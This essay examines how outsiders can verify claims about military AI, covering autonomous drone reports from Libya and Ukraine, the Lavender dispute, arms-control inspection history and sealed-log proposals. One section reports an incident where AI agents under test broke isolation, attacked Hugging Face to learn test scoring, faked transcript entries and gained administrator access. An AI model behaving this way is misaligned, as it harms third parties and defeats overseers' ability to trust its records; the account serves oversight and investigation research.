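Whether the Kargu-2 was first also depends on how "autonomous weapon" is defined. The panel's table also lists the Israeli-made Harpy among weapons that reached the government's side, and dates its identification seven weeks before the Kargu-2's. The Harpy selects which radar to attack, and such an attack can kill the radar's crew. Even if a Kargu-2 picked its own targets, it may not have been the first autonomous weapon in that war.

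The Kargu-2 was very probably in Libya, and its maker had advertised an autonomous mode. Nobody has shown publicly that any Kargu-2 attacked in that mode there, or that it killed anyone.

### The "Terminator mode" test in Ukraine

On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone-maker Aero Center. The headline stated the killings as fact. The Oxford Internet Institute, one commentator's university department, lists it as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

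SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) gives one of the fuller summaries of Kokhanovskyy's account. About two years earlier, he said, ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found. They sent back no video. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers" dead and "one truck" damaged.

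Kokhanovskyy's role is unclear. *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, on the Hungarian site PCWPlus, reports him as saying that his present company took no part but that he has first-hand information. He might have helped build the drones, or heard about the result from the people who launched them. None of these reports places him at the front that day.

The claim that the drones killed people is the weakest part of the story, because nobody saw them attack. The later flight found bodies and a truck on a stretch of front where artillery and other drones were regularly killing people. If, for illustration, such a flight would find this 90% of the time after a successful attack and 45% of the time after an attack that hit nothing, the finding doubles the odds that the attack succeeded, raising a 50% probability to 67%. A picture of the same ground taken just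 before the launch would be much stronger evidence, and so would an account of what happened to the drones that hit nothing. Russian troops may have recovered some of them. The settings on a recovered drone would be excellent evidence if Moscow let someone else examine it.

The date needs checking too. SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the best-known one near Bakhmut took place in the summer of 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counterattack, or the test may have happened a year earlier than reported. An exact date would let researchers look for matching Russian losses.

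He also has something to sell. He is developing a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, and he said of Ukraine's rule that a human must verify each strike, "I would love to operate without that restriction." But he volunteered that the test happened once and that nobody adopted the method, which does little to promote it.

Ukraine's defence ministry did not comment on the claimed 2024 test. It had reason to avoid either confirming or denying it. Confirming the test could have meant admitting to something the ministry's rules forbid, and denying it would have contradicted a businessman speaking at the Ukrainian embassy's own press event. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that officials at the event said humans make the final decision. That statement describes current policy and doesn't rule out one test in 2024.

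Smith argues that moving from drones that finish an attack to drones that pick the target is "more a doctrinal decision than an engineering breakthrough". This makes it quite believable that a Ukrainian unit tried letting drones pick targets. It is much less certain that these ten drones killed anyone, because the public has only one man's account of what others inferred.

### How one interview became "confirmed"

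Within days, several outlets were stating the claim more firmly, without any new evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported on 12 June that a drone manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings. But Kokhanovskyy made the claim, so he can't also confirm it. The same post changed "a couple" of soldiers to two, though it did include "if true".

Wilkins went further in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, reporting one drone instead of ten and saying that a piloted drone "confirmed" the attack, when the later flight found only the aftermath. SOFX wrote that "investigators" had concluded the drones were responsible. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), which draws on the same interview, mentions no investigators. Niles wrote that the drones were Kokhanovskyy's own and that Kokhanovskyy's company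 sent the follow-up flight, which is hard to reconcile with the Hungarian report that the company took no part.

The claim then reached the OECD's database of AI incidents, where *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* calls the test the "first confirmed instance of AI systems causing human deaths in combat". Like the database's March entry on Minab, this entry is AI-written and carries a disclaimer. Its description of the test as the first is hard to reconcile with the March entry, which had already said that AI recommendations contributed to deaths.

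A reader who counted these six accounts as six sources would be counting one man six times, which breaks the rule about independent sources. Tracing a claim back takes four steps:

1. Follow the links and the "according to" phrases until they reach someone who claims to know directly. In June 2026 they all led to the *New Scientist* interview.
2. Write down what that person said and how they could have known it.
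3. Compare the later versions with the original. A detail that appears only later is either new reporting or a mistake, and the outlet can be asked which.
4. Look for anything that doesn't come from the original, such as a second participant, a military document or a recovered drone. In August, Mako was still writing "if confirmed" and noted that Kyiv had not confirmed the test.

The Kargu-2 story changed in the same way. DroneXL's *First person killed by Turkish killer drone* said the United Nations had reported a death. Military Africa described the drone nosediving onto a retreating soldier, which is not in the panel's account. In 2022 Editorji wrote that the drone had been in a "highly efficient autonomous mode", citing another website that was quoting a UN document. The panel's two paragraphs don't contain that phrase; the closest is "highly effective combination", which describes different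 kinds of drone working together against air defences.

### "A human always decides": the dispute over Lavender

Officials more often claim the opposite, that people choose every target, and that claim needs just as much evidence. Israel's use of the Lavender tool in Gaza is a good test case because both sides have described the human role in some detail.

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officials, that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had marked someone. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about "20 seconds" on each target to make sure the person was male. Common Dreams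 quotes a source called B., who may or may not be the same person, as saying "just a few seconds".

According to ThePrint, the officials also said that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Checking that a target is male would catch few of those errors. If the software marks 1,000 people and 100 of them are not militants, the check removes any women among the 100 but leaves all the men.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied at once, in a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or that "tries to predict whether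 a person is a terrorist".

The denial about prediction is the easiest part to test, because an Israeli officer had already discussed the subject publicly. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The officer said the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021. The tool learns from data about people the army already suspects, then searches the rest of the population for people with similar data and gives them scores, which are predictions in the ordinary sense of the word.

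Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, but it could not examine Lavender. The IDF could reply that it had stopped using the tool by 2024, or that a score only suggests where an analyst should look and so doesn't "identify" anyone. Unless it makes one of these arguments, the officer's talk is better evidence than the denial, because the officer was explaining the work to an audience before anyone had made an accusation.

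The IDF's current account, IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, omits the earlier sentence about prediction and instead denies that its tools "autonomously select targets for attack". The unnamed officials had not quite alleged that, since they described people approving the targets, though very quickly. The IDF adds that an analyst always identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it and a commander decides whether to strike.

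Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal blog post that tries to reconcile the two accounts, is right that they overlap. A person could have approved every target, as the IDF maintains, and still have spent 20 seconds on each. The 20 seconds may also have been one person's share of a longer process, so "Israel spent 20 seconds on each target" claims too much. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue would all make reviews hasty. These are good reasons to find the sources believable, but they aren't evidence of how long the reviews took.

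The IDF says its procedures require a thorough, independent examination, but the officials said there was no such requirement early in the war. Both could be right only if the procedures changed or a wartime order overrode them. On its page, the IDF describes the regulations "in force" but doesn't say what applied in October 2023.

The officials admitted that they had reviewed decisions to kill people in 20 seconds, and their account is more credible because it reflects badly on them. But they risked less by speaking anonymously, and colleagues from one unit may share the same grievances. The IDF faces accusations of war crimes and would probably defend its procedures whether or not analysts followed them.

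A commander's approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The NZ Herald reported that, according to a former senior Israeli military official, reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from analysts or from AI, which made findings hard to evaluate. A commander relying on such reports could decide on every strike without knowing how much of the supporting intelligence came from AI.

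Outsiders can safely write that people approved the targets, because both sides agree on that. Several insiders have said that some reviews early in the war were cursory, and the IDF has published nothing that would disprove this. The orders in force in October 2023 would show what analysts had to check. A log of when each person opened and approved a target would show how long they took, provided that nobody could have altered it. The IDF's page gives no review times.

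## What arms-control verification offers, and where AI differs

The IDF could settle much of the argument over Lavender by publishing its wartime orders and approval logs, but nobody can force it to. Rival states faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when they had to decide whether to believe each other's statements about missiles, and they found ways to check without revealing all their secrets. Some of these methods could work for military AI, but the most reliable ones measure physical things, and inspectors can measure very little about software.

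### How inspectors check a state's word

Verification starts with a declaration, a state's formal account of its own weapons or activities. A good declaration is exact. It might list 40 missiles at a named base, with serial numbers, where a press office might say only that the country "respects its obligations". Analysts can then search satellite images for shelters or vehicles beyond those the listed missiles would need, and inspectors can arrive at short notice to count the missiles.

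If a state declares 40 missiles and inspectors find 41, the declaration is wrong, but the state may not have cheated. One missile may have come back from repair after an official drew up the list. Inspectors ask for an explanation, then look for evidence that would support it, such as the repair depot's records.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, went through these steps with North Korea. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples suggested that it had done so several times. The agency asked why, then asked to visit two sites that might hold the waste, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement. The agency had shown that North Korea's account did not fit the samples and that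 it would not let inspectors find out why, but not that it had a bomb.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could define failure to cooperate as a procedural violation, so nobody would have to prove what the state was hiding. By contrast, a defence ministry usually breaks no rule when it ignores a journalist's question.

Nuclear inspectors also distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is as described, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq mostly checked the material that Iraq had declared and missed a large undeclared weapons programme. Completeness is much harder to check because inspectors can't search a whole country for what was left off the list.

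The same distinction applies to ordinary official statements, such as a contractor's correct but incomplete list of test flights.

### Counting neutrons through a missile canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. This included the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the two missiles looked identical from the outside. An inspector at an SS-25 base therefore had only a Soviet officer's assurance that a closed canister did not contain an SS-20, and opening the warheads would have revealed secrets that no state shows its rivals.

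The solution relied on the fact that an SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 had one. The plutonium in the warheads constantly gives off neutrons, and some of them pass through the warhead, the missile and the canister wall. Inspectors could hold a neutron detector at agreed points outside the canister and compare the readings with those from a missile of known type. Three warheads give off more neutrons than one, and in a different pattern along the canister.

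Suppose a detector counts 100 neutrons a minute beside a one-warhead missile and 250 beside a three-warhead missile. These counts vary randomly, typically by about their square root, so most readings from the one-warhead missile would fall between 80 and 120. Random variation would be very unlikely to produce a reading of 240 from that missile.

The measurement revealed little else. The detector counted neutrons without making an image or recording their energies in detail. The count depends on how much plutonium there is, its exact composition and everything between it and the detector, so an inspector couldn't easily work out the warhead's design from the count.

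Inspectors used the neutron count to check whether a declaration was correct for the canisters they were shown. The count could not reveal an undeclared SS-20 in a forest, so the treaty also needed satellites and site visits.

### Sverdlovsk: testing a cover story against the wind

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military microbiology facility known as Compound 19. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that the facility had released spores into the air, which raised the question of whether Moscow was breaking the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

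For years no outsider could visit. In 1988 Soviet physicians toured the United States with autopsy data and described 96 cases, 79 of them from eating bad meat and 17 from skin contact. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had examined the evidence for the CIA, called their explanation "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe why Meselson doubted the American version:

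- Much of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors.
- An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.
- Washington's separate claim that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" had fallen apart.

These were good reasons to distrust the American account, but not evidence that meat was to blame. The evidence for meat came from the accused government, which had chosen what to show. But Meselson kept asking to see the city, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia let a team visit in 1992 and 1993.

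In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the cases without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They used gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a list of 68 dead that the government had used to pay compensation. The list came from KGB records, so the team checked it against the other sources. Of the 42 people in the autopsy notes, 41 were on the list, which suggests that it was nearly complete.

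The team then worked out where the victims had been:

1. They mapped 66 patients to their probable daytime locations in the week of 2 April. Of these, 57 fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from Compound 19. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it, and counting them at home brought the total to 60.
2. They looked for animal deaths. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.
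3. They narrowed down the date. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, which began on Monday 2 April. The first people fell ill on 4 April.
4. They checked the weather records from the city's airport. The wind blew along the line for most of 2 April, but in fewer than 2% of reports for the rest of the month.

Moving three people to their homes slightly favoured the airborne theory, but without that change, 57 out of 66 would have been nearly as convincing. It is extremely hard to see how bad meat could have killed people and sheep along a 50 km line that matched the wind on one particular day, though it could have killed people in one district. Autopsies also found the kind of damage that inhaled spores cause.

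The map could not show what Compound 19 had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that would fit defensive research. American experts thought it must have been pounds. People from the Soviet programme later said that staff had failed to replace a filter. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* adds that someone had removed the clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and that the machines then ran for several hours without one.

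American intelligence was right about the cause but wrong about some of the details. In a memorandum from about 1980, the CIA wrote that the Soviets had relied almost entirely on the military to deal with the outbreak, which it considered incriminating. The 1994 study found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical response. American analysts also thought that infected meat must have caused some of the deaths because they were spread over nearly two months, but inhaled spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness.

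In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional Communist Party chief in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that the military was responsible. Parts of the defence ministry kept denying it. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev argued that a leak was impossible because nobody on the base, Compound 19, had fallen ill, but the government's own compensation list includes five people who lived there.

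### Nyonoksa: changing statements and silent stations

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. Most of this table comes from Krzyzaniak's (2019) timeline of what officials said.

| August 2019 | What Russian officials said | What others could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Defence ministry: a liquid-fuelled engine exploded, and radiation was normal | The nearby city of Severodvinsk posted readings of a brief rise, then took the post down |
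| 10 | Rosatom, the state nuclear company: five employees died in a test involving "isotopic sources of fuel" | Two radiation-monitoring stations stopped sending data abroad |
| 13 | State weather agency: radiation rose briefly on 8 August | Three more stations stopped |
| 19 | President Putin: no increase in radiation near the site | The weather agency's report six days earlier |
| 20 | Deputy foreign minister: sharing the stations' data is voluntary | Two stations had resumed and were filling in the missing days |
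| 26 | Weather agency: it had detected four radioactive isotopes | Experts recognised them as products of nuclear fission |

Putin may have meant that radiation was no longer elevated on 19 August, which could have been true. The defence ministry's statement on the first day is much harder to justify, because the city's instruments had already recorded the rise.

The best evidence about the cause came from a Russian state agency. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack 2019) lists the isotopes it detected as strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. Barium-139 has a half-life of about 83 minutes, so it must have formed within hours of the measurement. A nuclear reactor would produce this mixture, but an "isotopic" power source, in the usual sense, would not, because it makes heat from the slow decay of a stored material. The finding went against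 the Russian government's interests, which makes it more credible than the ministry's reassurance.

The silent stations belong to a worldwide network that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs to detect secret nuclear tests. Russia had seven stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, reported that five had gone offline and that experts did not think this was chance. Pollack relays a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five would fail independently within days.

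A single innocent fault could also have taken the stations offline together. Suppose each station is offline 5% of the time. If failures are independent, at least five of the seven will be down at a given moment about 6 times in a million, so separate breakdowns are a very unlikely explanation. But the Russian authorities blamed network problems, and one network fault could cut off five or more stations at once. If such a fault is present 1% of the time, the chance is more than a thousand times higher.

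The timing makes a shared fault hard to believe. The first two stations to stop sending data were Dubna and Kirov, the closest to the accident. Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) reports a CTBTO simulation in which the plume could have reached them on 10 and 11 August, just as the data stopped. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) adds that the Defence Ministry, which had conducted the test, also ran the stations. Someone probably switched them off deliberately, either to avoid embarrassment or, as Pollack suggests, to stop foreigners working out the engine's design.

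Outside monitors made mistakes too. On 23 August the Norwegian monitoring centre NORSAR announced that it had detected a second explosion two hours after the first. Four days later it said the second event might have been mining in Finland. Norway's nuclear safety authority had also found radioactive iodine near the Russian border, but it said it does so six to eight times a year, so the finding was weak evidence of a link to the explosion.

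*U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019) reports a more specific account that a US official, Thomas DiNanno, gave in October. He said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed, where it had lain since a failed test in early 2018. The isotopes support his claim of a nuclear reaction. The public has only the word of American officials for the recovery. Those officials were also accusing Russia of a cover-up, and their account conflicts with Russia's statements that a test was under way. The recovery may well have happened, but it is much less certain than the nuclear reaction.

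### Why AI leaves inspectors less to measure

The accidents at Sverdlovsk and Nyonoksa released material that the government couldn't recover, and outsiders could test the official accounts against gravestones, weather records and air samples. But a military's records of its targeting software stay on its own computers unless it agrees to release them.

Governments have a real reason to refuse inspections. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), describe a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side learns how to win a war. When no arrangement can do both, states won't agree to limits, even if all of them would be better off with them.

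The neutron count worked because it let inspectors answer one question while revealing little else. An equivalent for targeting software is hard to find. A log detailed enough to show why a program mistook a bus for a missile launcher would also show an enemy how to disguise its launchers.

Software is also easy to change. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warn that making a human-controlled weapon autonomous might take only the flip of a software switch. They consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no hidden autonomous option. Even an inspector who read every line of code wouldn't know what someone installed the next day, whereas the Soviet Union could not have replaced its missiles that quickly.

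A state can't easily examine an AI model to see what it will do. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has nothing comparable. Researchers are trying to understand models by studying their internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

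Some AI projects are large enough to detect. Training a very large model can take thousands of specialised chips and months of electricity, and Baker and colleagues propose checking such projects with devices attached to the chips and meters that record power use. These checks could help verify a treaty on the largest models, but they would probably miss a drone's targeting program, which can run on one small processor.

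In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that verification has worked best when inspectors could tell the banned activity from civilian ones and when that activity was separate from the rest of the economy. They think a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions. Today's military AI mostly doesn't, because a targeting system may use the same language model that an office uses, on similar chips, and a delivery drone can also carry a bomb.

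### Sealed logs with fingerprints lodged in advance

To get around the hidden switch, Gubrud and Altmann suggest that inspectors check after each disputed attack whether a person ordered it, instead of trying to prove what a weapon can't do.

Their method uses a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one bit gives a different one, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

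1. When an operator orders an attack, the console saves a record. This could include what was on the screen, video of the operator's hands on the controls, the command itself, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The state keeps the record. A device with a published design, which they call a "glass box", stores only the hash and the time.
3. A second glass box on the weapon logs when it fired and receives the console's code over the control link. The order must come before the shot.
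4. Inspectors collect the hashes on regular visits, and a treaty organisation stores them.
5. If someone alleges that the weapon acted alone, the organisation asks for the record and recalculates its hash. If the two match, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

The state could still delete or withhold a record, but the organisation would hold the fingerprint of the missing file. Inspectors know how to follow up that kind of gap. The fingerprint would also weaken an excuse like CENTCOM's "no way of knowing", because the public would at least know that a record had once existed.

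A hash can't show that the original record was true. A state could connect a program that presses the button and feeds the glass box an old video of someone's hands. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. The method also doesn't cover weapons that have no glass box.

They also claim that a thief who stole the stored codes would learn nothing useful, but this seems too optimistic. Each code comes with a time stamp, so the thief could see how many attacks a console had ordered and when. The problem would be smaller if the exact times were stored inside the sealed records and the hashes were submitted in daily batches, but inspectors would then have weaker proof of when each record was made.

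Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together deter cheating on a scale large enough to matter. This is plausible for large programmes, which need extensive testing that is hard to hide, but less convincing for one unit that changes the settings on ten drones.

Gubrud and Altmann called the design a "conceptual sketch". No treaty organisation exists to store the hashes, and no armed force has publicly said that it lodges them with an outside body. But the basic technique is old and inexpensive, and it doesn't need a treaty. A legislature could require its armed forces to send a daily hash of their targeting logs to a court or an auditor, which would be a small addition to the record-keeping that the Senate's draft defence bill already proposes.

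### Guarantees built into the chip

A more ambitious idea is to use hardware to check the software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with an AI chip, that could confirm what the chip had run or block it from breaking agreed rules. In a drone, such a device might confirm that the software was the version a state had declared, or prevent the release of a weapon without a signal from an operator.

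That would be stronger than a log, since it could restrict what the drone does next as well as record what it did. But both sides would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build one of two processors whose outputs must match, and that inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished chips.

Sampling is more likely to catch large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. If inspectors test one chip in 1,000 and a state has altered 1,000 chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If the state has altered only 100, enough for a small swarm of drones, the chance is under 10%.

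Someone would also have to turn a promise such as "a human decides" into a rule that a processor can check. A chip can require a button press, but it can't detect whether the person looked at the target first. And a state at war could replace the guarded chip with an ordinary one. Aarne and Petrie raise both how to turn promises into rules and how to prevent chip swapping as open questions, and call the use of these devices in military systems "still quite speculative". No military is publicly known to use them to prove anything to outsiders.

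### Inspectors who read the logs in secret

A state could instead let a few vetted people read the real logs and publish only their conclusions. An inspector might confirm that an officer approved a strike after four minutes, without revealing what the officer saw. If the state had lodged hashes beforehand, the inspector could also confirm that the logs were the originals.

An audit by a government's own auditors is the most realistic option for a single country because such auditors already examine other weapons, as the U.S. Government Accountability Office did with the Patriot missile system. No auditor has published a comparable study of the software logs from an AI-assisted strike.

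The public would have to trust the inspectors without seeing the evidence. Inspectors can also answer a narrower question than the one people care about, as in the dispute over GAO's review of the 1997 sensor test. The armed forces would still decide what to show the inspectors, unless the law let inspectors search the archive themselves. Rival states would find this kind of access far harder to arrange, since each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

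### METR's six days at OpenAI

A recent civilian case gives some idea of what outside investigators can do with AI records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three researchers study what its agents had done. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

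*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the researchers' findings and working conditions in detail. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. Outsiders could not have established this from the damage alone, because the evidence was in the agents' messages and written reasoning.

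Like arms inspectors, the researchers also had to ask whether the records were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of their data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

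The researchers found it harder to establish whether the records were genuine. The agents had studied how to fake their own transcripts, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held them. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. A hash of each message, stored elsewhere as the message arrived, would have shown whether it had been altered.

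OpenAI controlled much of the inquiry:

- It set the dates to be covered, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- The agreed questions did not include whether its safeguards or its planned fixes were any good.
- The researchers had to request data and could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Nor could they run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut down.
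- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

They also had far too much text to read in six days, so they relied on an AI model to analyse most of it. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also running about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to describe the agents' behaviour charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had deceived them.

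The researchers took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is believable because it reflects badly on their independence, and it is a good argument for giving investigators a legal right of entry.

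A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, made that argument. The commenter called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, imposed by law if necessary. METR itself had called for broader inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would also cover how training had produced the behaviour, and could take weeks or months.

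The inquiry's report opens with a statement by the researchers that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This practice would suit armed forces well, because an investigator of a military strike could make the same statement without revealing any secrets, and readers would know whether redactions had hidden anything important to the findings.

No armed force has publicly let independent researchers read the raw records of an AI-assisted strike. The Pentagon still holds the Minab findings, for example. A military inquiry would also lack a check that was available in the Hugging Face case, because people hit by a missile have no logs to compare with the official records. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, and they agreed with the transcripts about when the agents lost access.

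### Is any of this feasible yet?

Fujimoto and Benz think that arms control is not ready for military AI. Negotiations take years, while the technology changes in months, and private companies develop much of it. They suggest that it may be too early for formal limits, and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about large data centres, but they still expect that states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They think the methods closest to ready are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying.

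Governments also have little political will for verification. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. If the two countries can't keep up missile inspections, they are unlikely to let each other inspect their targeting software soon.

The pessimists are right that nobody can yet verify from outside a promise such as "our drones will never attack without permission". Their case is weaker for statements about the past. To check whether an officer approved a particular strike, and what was on the screen at the time, investigators need an honest record, proof that nobody has changed it, and permission to read it. Engineers already know how to seal a record, and auditors already read secret ones. No rule yet forces armed forces to seal their records and let auditors read them, but a legislature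 can write one for its own country without waiting for a treaty.

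## Setting a standard of proof and stating a conclusion

Until a legislature requires sealed logs, outsiders will have to reach conclusions without them. They need a standard of proof, which is how much evidence they require before accepting a claim for a given purpose. Human rights investigators, intelligence analysts and armed forces have written rules for weighing evidence. Parts of these rules are worth borrowing, although they weren't designed for claims about targeting software.

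### What UN investigators require

Most UN missions that investigate wars and repression apply the standard behind the Minab finding, "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) collects the definitions they have used in *Commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions* (2015). The 2013 inquiry on North Korea, for example, required reliable information, consistent with other material, that would give "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person" reason to believe. OHCHR advises investigators to aim to back up each piece of information with two other independent sources, but says one can be enough if the original source is reliable and first-hand.

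A few missions have used the "balance of probabilities", which ordinarily means more likely than not. The name can mislead, so readers should also look for the definition. A 2010 inquiry into Israel's raid on an aid flotilla said it used this standard, but it also required evidence that made its members feel "sure of their conclusions", which is much stricter.

For example, in January 2026 an Iranian police commander said that his forces "did not use any firearms against the protestors". The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) contrasts this statement with videos that human rights groups had verified, witnesses' photographs of ammunition, and accounts from witnesses who saw security forces firing shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. The mission still called its information preliminary and said it couldn't verify the location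 of one video.

This approach works well for gunfire because witnesses can see a gun, but they can't see which program suggested a target. Consistency with other material is also too weak a test for claims about AI. If an armed force uses AI every day, the claim that AI picked a particular target fits almost everything else outsiders know, but so does the claim that it didn't. Investigators need evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false, meaning evidence with a likelihood ratio well away from 1.

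### How American intelligence analysts express doubt

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for their written assessments in directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive gives probability words fixed meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
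| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also separate how likely an event is ("probably") from how strong the evidence behind the judgement is ("low confidence"), and they must not state both in the same sentence. They should distinguish information from assumptions, consider other explanations and, where appropriate, say what would change their minds. Outsiders can copy all of these habits.

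ICD 203 doesn't specify how much evidence a given decision requires, though, or define high, moderate or low confidence. In a 2019 paper, researchers at the National Intelligence University found that agencies had filled this gap with different criteria, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework.

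Probabilities assigned to claims about AI may rest on little evidence. Someone who gives a 70% probability that software misidentified a building needs some idea of how often such software makes that mistake, and no outsider has good figures for this.

### Grading the source and the story separately

Armed forces in NATO use a two-part code to grade sources and information. It has been widely used since the 1940s, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). A letter from A to E grades the source's reliability, and F means nobody can judge it. A number from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable) grades the information itself, and 6 means nobody can judge its truth.

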